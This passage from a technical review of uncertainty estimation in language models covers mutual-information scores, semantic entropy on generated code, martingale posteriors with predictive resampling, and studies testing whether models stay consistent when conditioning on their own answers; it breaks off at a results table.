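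The method's estimate of 0.222 nats is 60% of the 0.368 nats it is meant to measure. It captures a much smaller share when the candidates are close together. If the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, one toss barely distinguishes the two. The mutual information between tosses is then 0.0008 nats, while the information about the bias is 0.020 nats, or 25 times as much. A low score may therefore mean that one more answer would not help much, even though the model still has much to learn.

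Putting more answers into the prompt narrows the gap. For the original unknown-bias model, two earlier tosses provide 0.285 nats of information about the next one, and three provide 0.327. However, a language model's design does not guarantee exchangeability, and the upper limit does not apply without it.

### Confident errors and negative dependence

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. All its answers fall into one group, so the joint probability and the product are both 1, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. More generally, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to a wrong answer and 0.01 to the right one, its score is at most 0.056 nats, while its epistemic uncertainty is 4.6 nats.

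Entropy also misses errors that a model makes repeatedly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces five wrong answers that all mean the same thing. Their *semantic entropy*, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, is zero. *Uncovering Confident Failures* tries to detect such errors by measuring how much the answers of several models of similar size disagree. This can expose an error that only one of the models makes, but not one they all share.

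A high value can also mislead, because mutual information can be high whether seeing an answer makes the model more or less likely to repeat it. For example, a model with no uncertainty about its fair coin might treat the tosses as a list without repeats, always predicting tails after heads and heads after tails. It would score 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers and three times the score of the unknown-bias model. The confidence ratio would reveal this problem because it rises above 1 when a repeat becomes less likely. A tester can make the same check here by confirming that J(a,a) is at least P(a) × M(a) for every group. The earlier model that has no uncertainty about its fair coin but copies the last toss 70% of the time also passes this check, even though it scores 0.082 nats.

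### A test on generated code

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that earlier work, including iterative prompting, mostly covered special kinds of question answering. Sharma and David's study is an exception. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 831 tasks from programming competitions, and asked whether a model's uncertainty predicted how many test cases its top-ranked program would pass.

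They sampled five programs per problem and recorded each program's probability. In one more round, they appended each program to the original prompt, asked for more programs, and used the new programs' probabilities as the conditional predictions.

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so Sharma and David grouped programs by behaviour. They compared programs using *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols that stand for any possible input and records which conditions lead to which results. Two programs belong in the same group if no input makes them behave differently. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so they stopped the search after ten seconds per pair and treated the programs as equivalent if they had found no difference. This may group programs that behave differently but are hard to analyse, which lowers the estimated uncertainty. They put each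 invalid program in its own group.

The table shows the correlation between each score and the share of test cases passed for the 239 easy problems. A useful measure of uncertainty should have a strongly negative correlation, while a useful measure of confidence should have a positive one.

| Score | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | codegen-6B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.56 | −0.24 |
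| Semantic entropy, equal weights | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information, length-normalised | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Mutual information, original grouping for text | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Probability of the top-ranked program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

On medium problems, tested only with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation for mutual information was −0.24. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in test results, and one of −0.56 for about 31%. With the original method of grouping text, neither model's result was statistically significant, so the method needed a definition of equivalence suited to programs.

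Sharma and David suggest that semantic entropy did better than mutual information because the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. This explains why mutual information had no advantage and may partly explain why it did worse. When a problem has only one correct behaviour, a model that treated the program in its prompt as certainly correct would always produce another program with the same behaviour, so its mutual information would equal its entropy. Real models don't do this perfectly, so on such problems the second round of prompting mostly adds noise to an already useful score.

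Sharma and David also compute semantic entropy in an unusual way. They add up −log p for each group without weighting the terms by p, so the score depends heavily on the number of groups. The number of different behaviours among five programs may be all that predicted correctness in their study. They leave open whether that number is directly linked to correctness.

The reported p-values may not be based on all 239 problems. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation of −0.22 has a p-value of 0.03, which would fit a sample of about 100 problems. With all 239, the p-value would be below 0.001. If some problems were left out, the methods may not all have been tested on the same ones.

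### Answer length

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues mostly worked with answers of about one word, but the programs in Sharma and David's study averaged around 200 tokens. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. One of their programs had a log-probability of −850, and e^−850 is too small for standard 64-bit numbers, which round it to zero. Without a correction for this, the method produced no usable result.

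They used *length normalisation*, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens (and by a further constant) before converting it back to a probability. This avoids the zeros but can also erase the dependence the method is supposed to measure.

Suppose a model gives equal probability to five different programs of 200 tokens each, and seeing one of them raises that program's log-probability by 20. The shown program is then nearly 500 million times as likely as any of the others, and the mutual information is 1.61 nats, the maximum for five answers. Dividing the log-probabilities by the length of 200 tokens reduces this increase to 0.1. The shown program's share is then 0.216, compared with 0.196 for each of the others, and the mutual information falls to 0.0008 nats. This flattening could be another reason for the weak correlations on code. Semantic entropy is less affected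 because it still reflects the number of groups when all the programs have similar weights.

It would be better to keep the log-probabilities and subtract the largest from each before exponentiating. This prevents the results from all rounding to zero and leaves their ratios unchanged. But in long texts, small differences per token add up to very large ratios, so one program often gets nearly all the weight and the estimate depends almost entirely on a single sample.

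Longer answers are also harder to group. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that they fall into more groups, and that newer models tend to write longer answers. On five question-answering datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for Llama2-7B. When almost every answer has its own group, entropy computed from group sizes is nearly the same for all questions. Mutual information could still vary, since it depends on how each answer changes the model's predictions, but changes caused by wording would then be counted as changes caused by meaning.

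### Number of samples and cost

With n samples, the method needs n² probabilities, one for each sampled answer after each shown answer. The scores cannot exceed ln n nats, because n answers form at most n groups.

| Sampled answers | Conditional probabilities | Pairs to compare for grouping | Highest possible score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 | 2.30 |
| 30 | 900 | 435 | 3.40 |

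Semantic entropy requires the same samples and comparisons but none of the conditional probabilities. Scoring an existing text is faster than generating one because the model can process all its tokens at once, so computing these probabilities adds a moderate amount of time for short answers. Sharma and David's version adds more because it generates new programs in the second round.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, tested up to 20 samples and found no significant gain beyond ten. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used ten samples for all their measures, including mutual information, while Tomov and colleagues used 30 to estimate a model's distribution over meanings. Ten may not be enough for mutual information, because it depends on a table of pairs of answers, and an answer missing from the sample removes both a row and a column from that table.

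### Access to log-probabilities

Many developers of closed models show users the text a model generates but not its probabilities. Sharma and David had to use gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI's latest models at the time did not provide log-probabilities. But *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports semantic entropy computed from log-likelihoods for three models, including GPT-5.2. Even where probabilities are available, an interface may return them only for text the model has just generated. That is enough for semantic entropy, but step 2 requires the probability of text that the tester supplies.

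Semantic entropy can be computed without the model's probabilities by giving every sampled answer the same weight. In Sharma and David's study, this changed the correlation for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only from −0.56 to −0.51. They did not try equal weights with mutual information, which requires the model's actual probabilities to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If every sampled answer had a weight of 1/n after every prompt, showing the model an earlier answer could not change the prediction, and the score would always be zero.

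A tester could instead generate many new answers after each shown answer and count how often each group occurs. But in a limited sample, answers look dependent even when they are independent. With K equally likely answers and N sampled pairs, chance alone produces an apparent mutual information of about (K − 1)²/(2N) nats. For ten answers and 200 pairs, that is 0.2 nats, almost as much as the unknown-bias model's real dependence. Reducing this error to 0.01 nats would take about 4,000 pairs per question.

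## Recovering a full distribution from a long run of generated answers

The mutual information between two answers understates a model's uncertainty from lack of knowledge, because conditioning on one answer removes only part of that uncertainty. Over a long run of self-generated answers, the remaining uncertainty shrinks and the run settles on a value. The spread of these values across runs measures all of the initial uncertainty. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) developed this idea into a general statistical method.

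### How predictions can imply an unknown quantity

A conventional Bayesian model lists the possible values of its unknowns, such as a coin's bias, and gives each a probability. A language model contains no such list, only a rule for predicting the next answer from the previous ones. But if its predictions are exchangeable for sequences of every length, de Finetti's theorem shows that the rule implies a list anyway. There is then a distribution over some unknown θ such that, for every length n,

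p(y1,…,yn|x) = average over θ of f_θ(y1) × … × f_θ(yn)

Here f_θ(y) is the probability of answer y given θ. We can take θ to be the true distribution q itself, so the implied distribution over θ describes the model's uncertainty about q.

The theorem applies only to a sequence that could go on forever. A model that treats two tosses as a list without repeats gives "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" a probability of 0.5 each, so the order does not matter. But no mixture of biased coins can rule out both two heads and two tails. The theorem does not apply here because the list can't continue without a third toss repeating one of the first two.

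De Finetti's theorem guarantees that the distribution over θ exists but gives no way to find it. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that, under mild conditions, if we generate an endless sequence from the model's own predictions and compute θ from that sequence, the result has exactly the implied distribution. We can therefore sample θ without listing its possible values. Fong and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about observations nobody has made yet, since anyone who had seen the whole population would know θ. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that the method requires only a predictive model, which may be easier to choose well now that powerful general-purpose models exist.

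### The martingale property

Fong and colleagues replace exchangeability with a weaker requirement. Let h stand for the answers so far. When the model adds one more answer of its own, its average new prediction must equal its current one:

Σ p(y′|h,x) p(y|h,y′,x) = p(y|h,x), summed over all answers y′

A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. The unknown-bias model meets this requirement on its first toss, because 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5. The requirement exists because a self-generated answer contains no new information about the world. If a model's probability of "metformin" rose on average after each answer it generated, the run would add a bias that was not in the original prediction.

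The martingale property also makes the predictions converge, a result known as Doob's martingale convergence theorem. If the model's probability of heads were the price of a share, a trader could buy whenever it falls to 0.4 and sell when it next reaches 0.6. Each completed round would earn 0.2. But the average next price always equals the current one, so no trading strategy makes a profit on average. The price can't go below zero, so a final, unfinished round loses at most 0.4. The average number of completed rounds is therefore at most 0.4/0.2 = 2. The same argument works for any two prices, so the predictions can't swing back and forth forever and must approach a limit.

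The limit is random because it depends on which answers the model generates. Its average over many runs is the original prediction p(y|x), so generating answers does not make that prediction any better or worse, but it does show how much the limit varies between runs. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the variance of the limit is the sum of the average squared changes at each step. If the model already treats the answers as independent draws from a known distribution, its prediction never changes and the variance is zero. If q is uncertain under the model, the limit is one of the values of q possible under the model, and the variance is the model's epistemic variance.

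Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, but some models with the property are not exchangeable. For example, a model could have the property even if it ignored the first answer and learned only from later ones. A test on pairs of answers would then detect no ignorance, even though a long run of answers would reveal some.

Testing for the martingale property can also expose an error that coherence checks on pairs miss. The model that copies the last toss of a fair coin 70% of the time passes all of those checks. But after one head, it predicts heads with probability 0.7, and one toss later its prediction averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it does not have the martingale property. In a long run, its prediction keeps jumping between 0.7 and 0.3, but the share of heads settles near 50% every time, which correctly indicates no uncertainty about the coin's bias.

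### Predictive resampling

Fong and colleagues call their procedure *predictive resampling*. For a question put to a language model, it would go as follows:

1. Start with the real answers available, if there are any.
2. Draw an answer from the model's current prediction.
3. Add that answer to the input and compute the new prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N answers.
5. Record the quantity of interest, such as the share of answers that were heads or the final prediction for heads.
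6. Go back to step 1 and start a new run, until there are enough runs to show the spread.

The recorded values are a sample from what Fong and colleagues call the *martingale posterior*. It equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the predictions come from a Bayesian model and the recorded quantity is that model's parameter.

Step 3 is essential because sampling 1,000 answers from the question alone, without feeding any back, only reproduces the marginal prediction. Both coin models would then give about 50% heads in every run. The usual statistical bootstrap also draws repeatedly from a fixed distribution, and it measures how an estimate would vary if someone collected the data again. Predictive resampling instead keeps the real data fixed and fills in the missing data.

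In one demonstration, Fong and colleagues drew ten numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. The model's estimate of the mean was 1.84. They then generated 1,000 more numbers in each run, and the estimate settled at a different value from run to run. The distribution of these values nearly matched the exact Bayesian answer, a normal distribution centred on 1.84 with a variance of 1/11.

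For harder problems, each run generated 5,000 further data points. On the speeds of 82 galaxies, 1,000 runs took 2 seconds, while a conventional Bayesian method took 25 seconds. The runs were fast because a simple formula updated the prediction after each new point. A language model has no such formula and must process an input that grows with every answer.

### What the long run adds to a pair of answers

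Suppose a model knows nothing about a coin and, after s heads in n tosses, predicts heads with probability

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Before any toss, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. One head raises it to 2/3, and one tail lowers it to 1/3. The pair formula for the epistemic variance gives 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12.

The predictions are a martingale. If the current prediction is p, the number of heads after the next toss is s + 1 with probability p and s otherwise, so the average new prediction is (s + 1 + p)/(n + 3). Since s + 1 = p(n + 2), this equals p(n + 3)/(n + 3) = p.

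To find where the runs settle, count the heads. After two tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so is the probability of two tails. This leaves 1/3 for one of each, so 0, 1 and 2 heads are equally likely. The pattern continues. If all n + 1 possible counts are equally likely after n tosses, a count of s after the next toss can arise in two ways: from s − 1 heads followed by a head, or from s heads followed by a tail. Its probability is

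[1/(n + 1)] × [s/(n + 2) + (n + 1 − s)/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

which is the same for every s. As the run grows, the share of heads therefore becomes equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1. A uniform distribution on this range has a variance of 1/12, the value that the pair gave.

Pair predictions are enough to find the variance, but not the shape of the distribution. A model that assigns equal probability to its coin landing heads 79% or 21% of the time makes almost the same pair predictions as the uniform model. But in its long runs, the fraction of heads settles at one of only those two values. The uniform model gives a 10% chance that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time, while the two-value model gives none. Long runs can also be used to split the total uncertainty, in bits, into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The total is 1 bit for both models, but the epistemic part is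 0.28 bits for the uniform model and 0.26 bits for the two-value model.

Real runs have to stop somewhere. For the uniform model, the error from stopping after N tosses depends on which quantity we record in step 5:

| Tosses per run | Variance of the final prediction, as a share of 1/12 | Variance of the share of heads, as a share of 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 300% |
| 10 | 83% | 120% |
| 100 | 98% | 102% |

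The final prediction understates the epistemic variance because some uncertainty remains when the run stops. The share of heads overstates it because a short run also includes the randomness of the tosses. Recording both gives a range that contains the right value for this model.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines epistemic uncertainty for free text in a way that allows for finite runs. The user chooses a loss, which measures how bad it is to give one answer when another is correct. Epistemic uncertainty is the expected loss from the best answer the model can choose now, minus the average expected loss from the best answer it could choose after adding generated examples to its input. For the coin, with squared error as the loss, this is the variance of the final prediction in the table. In general, a finite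 run gives a lower bound. The bound is exact if nothing could reduce the loss or if one more example would remove all the reducible part. Wang and Holmes add that the shortfall may not matter in practice, because if a user can collect only ten real examples, any doubt remaining after ten is effectively irreducible.

However, no run is long enough to show why a model's predictions change. The formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) also describes Pólya's urn, which starts with one ball for heads and one for tails. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same kind. A language model that knew a coin was fair but copied earlier answers in proportion to how often they had appeared could behave exactly like this urn. Its predictions would be exchangeable, and the share of heads could settle anywhere between 0 and 1 from one run to the next, even though the model had nothing to learn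 about the coin.

### Bagging, when the spread is too narrow

Even when a model's predictions are consistent with one another, the spread can be wrong because the model is wrong. The standard test is *coverage*. If we collected data many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) shows that intervals from predictive resampling can contain the true value far less often than they should.

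The cause is a mismatch between two variances. The width of the interval depends on how far the runs spread out from their common starting point, which the model's own predictions determine. The error of the interval's centre depends on how much that starting point would change with a different set of real data. Let r be the variance between runs divided by the variance between data sets. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of

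2Φ(1.96√r) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The coverage is right when r = 1. If the model predicts future data with only half their real variance, r is 1/2 and coverage drops to 83%.

Wang and colleagues correct this by *bagging*, which means combining results from many resampled versions of the data. They draw n items from the n real ones with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the model to this resampled set, start a few runs from it, then repeat the process with other resampled sets and pool all the runs. Starting 20 runs from each of 50 sets requires no more generated data than starting 1,000 from the original set, but the model must be refitted 50 times.

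The pooled runs vary for both reasons, so their variance is the sum of the two. Coverage becomes 2Φ(1.96√(1 + r)) − 1, which is never below 95%. These are some of the results, with the model's assumptions wrong in the first three rows:

| What the 95% intervals estimate | Coverage without bagging | Coverage with bagging |
|---|---|---|
| A mean, when the model predicts half the real variance | 77–86% | 97–99.5% |
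| Non-zero regression coefficients, ridge estimate as the start | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Non-zero regression coefficients, spike-and-slab estimate as the start | 70.2% | 94.7% |
| The 75th percentile of skewed data | 32.5–44.5% | 81–92.5% |

(A ridge estimate shrinks all coefficients towards zero, and a spike-and-slab estimate shrinks most of them almost to zero.)

The improvement comes with wider intervals. If the model was right to begin with, bagging doubles the variance, so in large samples the intervals are about 40% wider than necessary. They can widen much more in smaller samples. In the regression test with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, bagging made the ridge intervals nearly four times as long even when the model's assumptions were correct, and raised coverage of the non-zero coefficients only from 90.5% to 91.4%.

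Bagging also can't correct a model that would converge to the wrong value even with unlimited real data. The coverage guarantee applies to the value the model would converge to, which may differ from the truth.

Bagging is hard to apply to language models mainly because it needs real data to resample, and a question alone provides none. A prompt with worked examples provides some, but resampling would put duplicates into the prompt, which might encourage the model to copy. Wang and colleagues' experiments used regression and quantile models, so the effect on a language model is unknown.

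### Bounding uncertainty with one extra question

Predictive resampling suits prompts with worked examples, because the model can generate more examples of the same kind. But long runs take a lot of compute, and the model's predictions may depend on the order of the examples. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) replaces the long run with one well-chosen extra question.

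Let Y be the answer to the question of interest, U the model's own answer to an extra question z, and θ the unknown that governs both. As with two answers to the same question, U can't provide more information about Y than θ does:

H(Y) − average of H(Y|U) ≤ I(Y;θ)

The right side is the epistemic uncertainty, so the left side, which we can compute from the model's predictions, is a lower bound on it. Subtracting both sides from the total uncertainty H(Y) shows that the average of H(Y|U) is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty. Both bounds hold for every z, so Jayasekera and colleagues look for the z that makes them tightest. If z is the original question, the lower bound is the mutual information between successive answers.

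Bounds based on a single extra answer can be loose. For the uniform coin model, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.92 after one toss, so at most 0.92 bits are aleatoric and at least 0.08 are epistemic. The true values are 0.72 and 0.28.

The procedure for a classification task has five steps:

1. Shuffle the worked examples several times and average the model's predictions for the question over the different orders. Treat every later prediction in the same way.
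2. Create candidate questions z by changing the original slightly, or by having another language model rephrase it.
3. For each candidate, add each possible answer U to the prompt in turn and compute the new prediction for the original question.
4. Average these predictions, weighting them by the probability of U. Discard the candidate if the KL divergence of this average from the original prediction exceeds a chosen limit.
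5. Among the remaining candidates, take the lowest average entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty, capped at the total, and count the rest of the total as epistemic.

Step 4 checks the martingale property for a single step, using z instead of a repeat of the question. Without this check, the search for the lowest entropy could favour candidates that make the model overconfident. In a test with a simple yes-or-no task, repeating the original question exactly gave the lowest aleatoric estimates but also larger KL divergences than changing it slightly, as we would expect if some of the drop in entropy came from copying. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check does not prove that the model is consistent.

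In tests on synthetic data with Qwen2.5-14B, the estimates followed the expected pattern. Estimated epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the worked examples and fell as their number grew, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the two classes overlapped.

They also used the estimates in a game with five buttons, one of which paid out more often than the others. The player picks the button with the highest sum of expected reward and a multiple of its uncertainty, so that uncertain buttons get tried. Using total variance as the uncertainty makes the player keep choosing buttons whose rewards are merely noisy. Using epistemic variance instead reduced the average loss in the worst 30% of runs in all six settings. In one setting, it fell from 0.199 to 0.092 per turn. The average loss over all runs fell in only four of the six.

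The results on real questions were weaker. The task was to recognise questions from a different dataset than the worked examples, and it covered all six combinations of three yes-or-no datasets. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four combinations, but its AUC was below 0.5, worse than guessing, in three.

Jayasekera and colleagues also tried a version of the long run in which they had the language model generate further examples and fitted simpler statistical models to the result. The estimates depended heavily on which simple model they chose, and the total uncertainty did not match the entropy of the language model's predictions. Recording the language model's predictions directly, as in step 5 of predictive resampling, would avoid having to choose a simpler model.

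### Checking whether a model suits a task

All these estimates assume that the model's implied distribution over θ is a reasonable one for the task. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use generated examples to test this assumption against real ones. Their method adapts a standard Bayesian check, which asks whether real data look like data that the model would produce. The user needs n worked examples for the prompt and a separate set of real examples for the test:

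1. Have the model extend the n examples with a run of generated ones. The extended list stands in for one possible value of θ.
2. Given this list, generate n fresh examples independently of one another.
3. Compute the average negative log-probability per token of the fresh examples, and do the same for the real test examples. A higher value means more surprising text.
4. Repeat with new runs. The *generative predictive p-value* is the share of runs in which the fresh examples are at least as surprising as the real ones.

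A low p-value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real examples than to the ones it generates, so it probably does not suit the task. Jesson and colleagues prove that this p-value equals the one from sampling θ directly if the runs are infinitely long and conditions like those of Doob's theorem hold. They leave the error from finite runs to future work.

They tested the check on Llama-2 7B with four tasks. The model did well at judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. It did little better than chance when deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. With 20 runs of only ten generated examples each, the check distinguished the two kinds of task better than chance at every p-value threshold they tried, and a threshold of 0.05 generally worked best. A version that skips step 1 needs less compute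 and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more of the tasks the model could not do.

In tests on numerical data, the long run's p-values were lower when the model's predictions had larger errors, so they also indicated whether the prompt contained enough examples. The p-values from the version that uses less compute showed no such relationship.

Four language tasks are a small sample. The score also averages over every token in an example, and in these tasks the question has many tokens and the label only a few, so the check may detect unfamiliar questions more than an inability to answer them. A model can also pass the check when it can only guess the label. If the questions are typical of those the model generates but it gives both labels a probability of 0.5, the real labels score exactly the same as its own, and the p-value does not indicate a problem.

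## Whether language models stay consistent when they condition on their own answers

Predictive resampling relies on the martingale property, which requires a model's average prediction to stay the same as the model adds its own answers to the input. The design of a language model doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to test it. Two papers test it directly, one with synthetic data and the other with multiple-choice questions. Several others measure how closely models follow the laws of probability in related settings.

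### Why a change in the average is an error

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has results for 50 of them. To decide whether to continue, it uses a language model to generate the other 50 results many times over. The model can predict the result for patient 51 from the 50 real results alone, or it can first generate results for other missing patients and add them to its input. Averaged over many repetitions, both methods should give the same prediction, because the generated results add no information about the drug. If the second average is higher, the model has invented evidence that the drug works. Falck and colleagues call this an *introspective hallucination*.

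Changes within a single run show what the model does not know, so they are not errors. But if they did not cancel out on average, the runs would not be centered on the model's original prediction, and it would be unclear whose uncertainty their spread measured.

### Three synthetic tasks

Falck and colleagues chose tasks simple enough to compare with an exact Bayesian model:

- tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
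- numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- written records of patients with an invented disease, which 70% of those with a fever have and 30% of those without

Each prompt stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution, and listed n real ones. The model then generated m more. For the coins and the numbers, n was 20, 50 or 100, m was half or twice n, and there were 200 runs per setting. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in a few settings, GPT-4.

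The first test statistic is the average of the first half of each run minus the average of the second half. It should be near zero if the average prediction is stable. For the normal distribution, Falck and colleagues also applied this statistic to the squares of the numbers to detect changes in the numbers' spread.

The second statistic compares pairs of neighbouring answers with pairs further apart. In an exchangeable sequence, the distance between two answers does not affect how strongly they are related. The earlier model that copies the last toss of a fair coin 70% of the time passes the first test because its share of heads stays at 50%. It fails the second because two neighbouring tosses are both heads 35% of the time, but two tosses with one between them are both heads only 29% of the time.

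Both statistics vary by chance, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model 300 times. They counted a language model as deviating if its result fell outside the middle 95% of the Bayesian results.

### Short runs and long runs

After 50 real coin tosses, most models passed both tests on runs of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common on runs of 100 tosses. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, the share of 1s kept rising as the run went on.

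Falck and colleagues suggest that length matters because a model has a small chance of going off track with each answer, so longer runs are more likely to go wrong. If that chance were 1%, 22% of runs of 25 answers would go wrong, and 63% of runs of 100. They therefore concentrated on short runs and removed outliers, which makes their tests easier to pass.

The other tasks produced failures even on short runs. With a mean of −1, 100 real numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71, which no Bayesian model with this information would produce, because the prompt gave the variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that. With a mean of 0, models often passed on short runs. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian results.

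GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were the only models tested that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, and Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made them less consistent. The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 coin sequences like those in the test. The fine-tuned model came closer to the Bayesian results but still failed some checks.

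### How uncertainty should shrink with more data

A third test concerns the spread between runs, which is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Falck and colleagues calculated the share of 1s in each run and measured the width of the range containing the middle half of these shares. For a Bayesian model, this width should halve when the amount of real data and the length of the runs both quadruple. They used a fair coin and short runs, the only setting in which every model had roughly passed the first two tests.

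For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the range shrank too slowly as the number of real tosses grew. GPT-3.5's range was also too narrow when there were few real tosses. A strong initial belief that the coin was fair could explain this, but it would have kept the range narrow with more data too. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate. A model's average prediction can therefore be stable while its estimate of how much it doesn't know is wrong.

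### How small the errors need to be

Exact consistency is an unrealistic standard for a trained network. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' conditional beliefs satisfied four inequalities that follow from the laws of probability. It found that all four held for at most 0.206% of the pairs of statements, whatever the model and subject. It is more useful to measure how large the violations are and how much error they cause.

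Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They measure the model's extra log loss compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor and prove that it has two parts. One part remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orders of the examples. The other comes from using a single order, and averaging removes it. After 256 observations with two possible values, the total extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B model.

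That error is negligible in a forecast, but not in a measurement of ignorance. After 256 tosses, an ideal observer knows the coin's bias so well that the next toss has only about 1/(2 × 256) nats of epistemic uncertainty, or 0.003 bits. The models' errors are roughly four to seven times that. Falck and colleagues make the same point about variance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so any inconsistency has to shrink faster. Larger errors are tolerable when the prompt contains only a question, because the model may then have much more to learn. The unknown-bias model, for example, starts with 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

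Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) also supplied the data themselves in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Every model they tested leaned towards heads before seeing any flips. After that, the predictions resembled Bayesian updates with gradual forgetting, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor γ. With instruction tuning, the best-fitting γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral 7B.

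Forgetting is sensible when a coin's bias can change. But if the same rule governed a run of self-generated tosses, it would ruin the estimate of ignorance. Once the model has seen many tosses, each new toss y, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, changes the probability of heads from p to

p′ = p + (1 − γ)(y − p)

The average of y is p, so the average prediction does not change, and the martingale property holds exactly. The prediction must therefore settle, but its steps become small only when p approaches 0 or 1, so every run ends in either all heads or all tails. The model would appear completely uncertain about the coin's bias, however many real tosses it had been given. With γ = 0.88, the variance between runs would reach about three quarters of its maximum after 100 self-generated tosses.

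Models also depart from Bayesian updating in ways other than forgetting. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed coin flips to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. If a model generated the flips itself, overshooting would amplify whichever side came up first.

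Training on suitable data can reduce sensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions in a task where order carried no information, but it did change them, as it should, in a task where each trial depended on the previous answer.

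### Asking the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from synthetic data to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in a single list, one letter per line. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the model's exact probabilities at every step instead of estimating them from samples.

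Llama's average probabilities on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues call this *belief drift* and compare it to burn-in, the early part of a simulation that statisticians discard because it still depends on the starting point. They tentatively suggest that the list of earlier answers gives the model information about how varied its own predictions are, and that one or two answers give too little.

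The first of two proposed remedies is to start the list with *seed answers*. The tester asks the model the question several times, each time separately, and puts the answers into the prompt. In the CommonsenseQA example, five seed answers largely removed the drift.

The second is to fine-tune the model with a *self-consistency loss*. For a given question, the model generates several runs. The trainer averages the predictions across runs at an early position and at a later one, then minimises

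−Σ p_later(y) log p_early(y)

Training holds the later prediction fixed and moves the earlier one towards it, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Kim and colleagues prove that a small loss limits the drift. If the KL divergence between the later and earlier predictions is at most ε, the average probability they give any answer differs by at most √(ε/2), or about 0.07 for ε = 0.01 nats. The training questions came only from CommonsenseQA, but drift also fell on two other benchmarks, AI2-ARC and TinyMMLU.

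### Accuracy and calibration

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the benchmarks. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA calibration error | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU calibration error |
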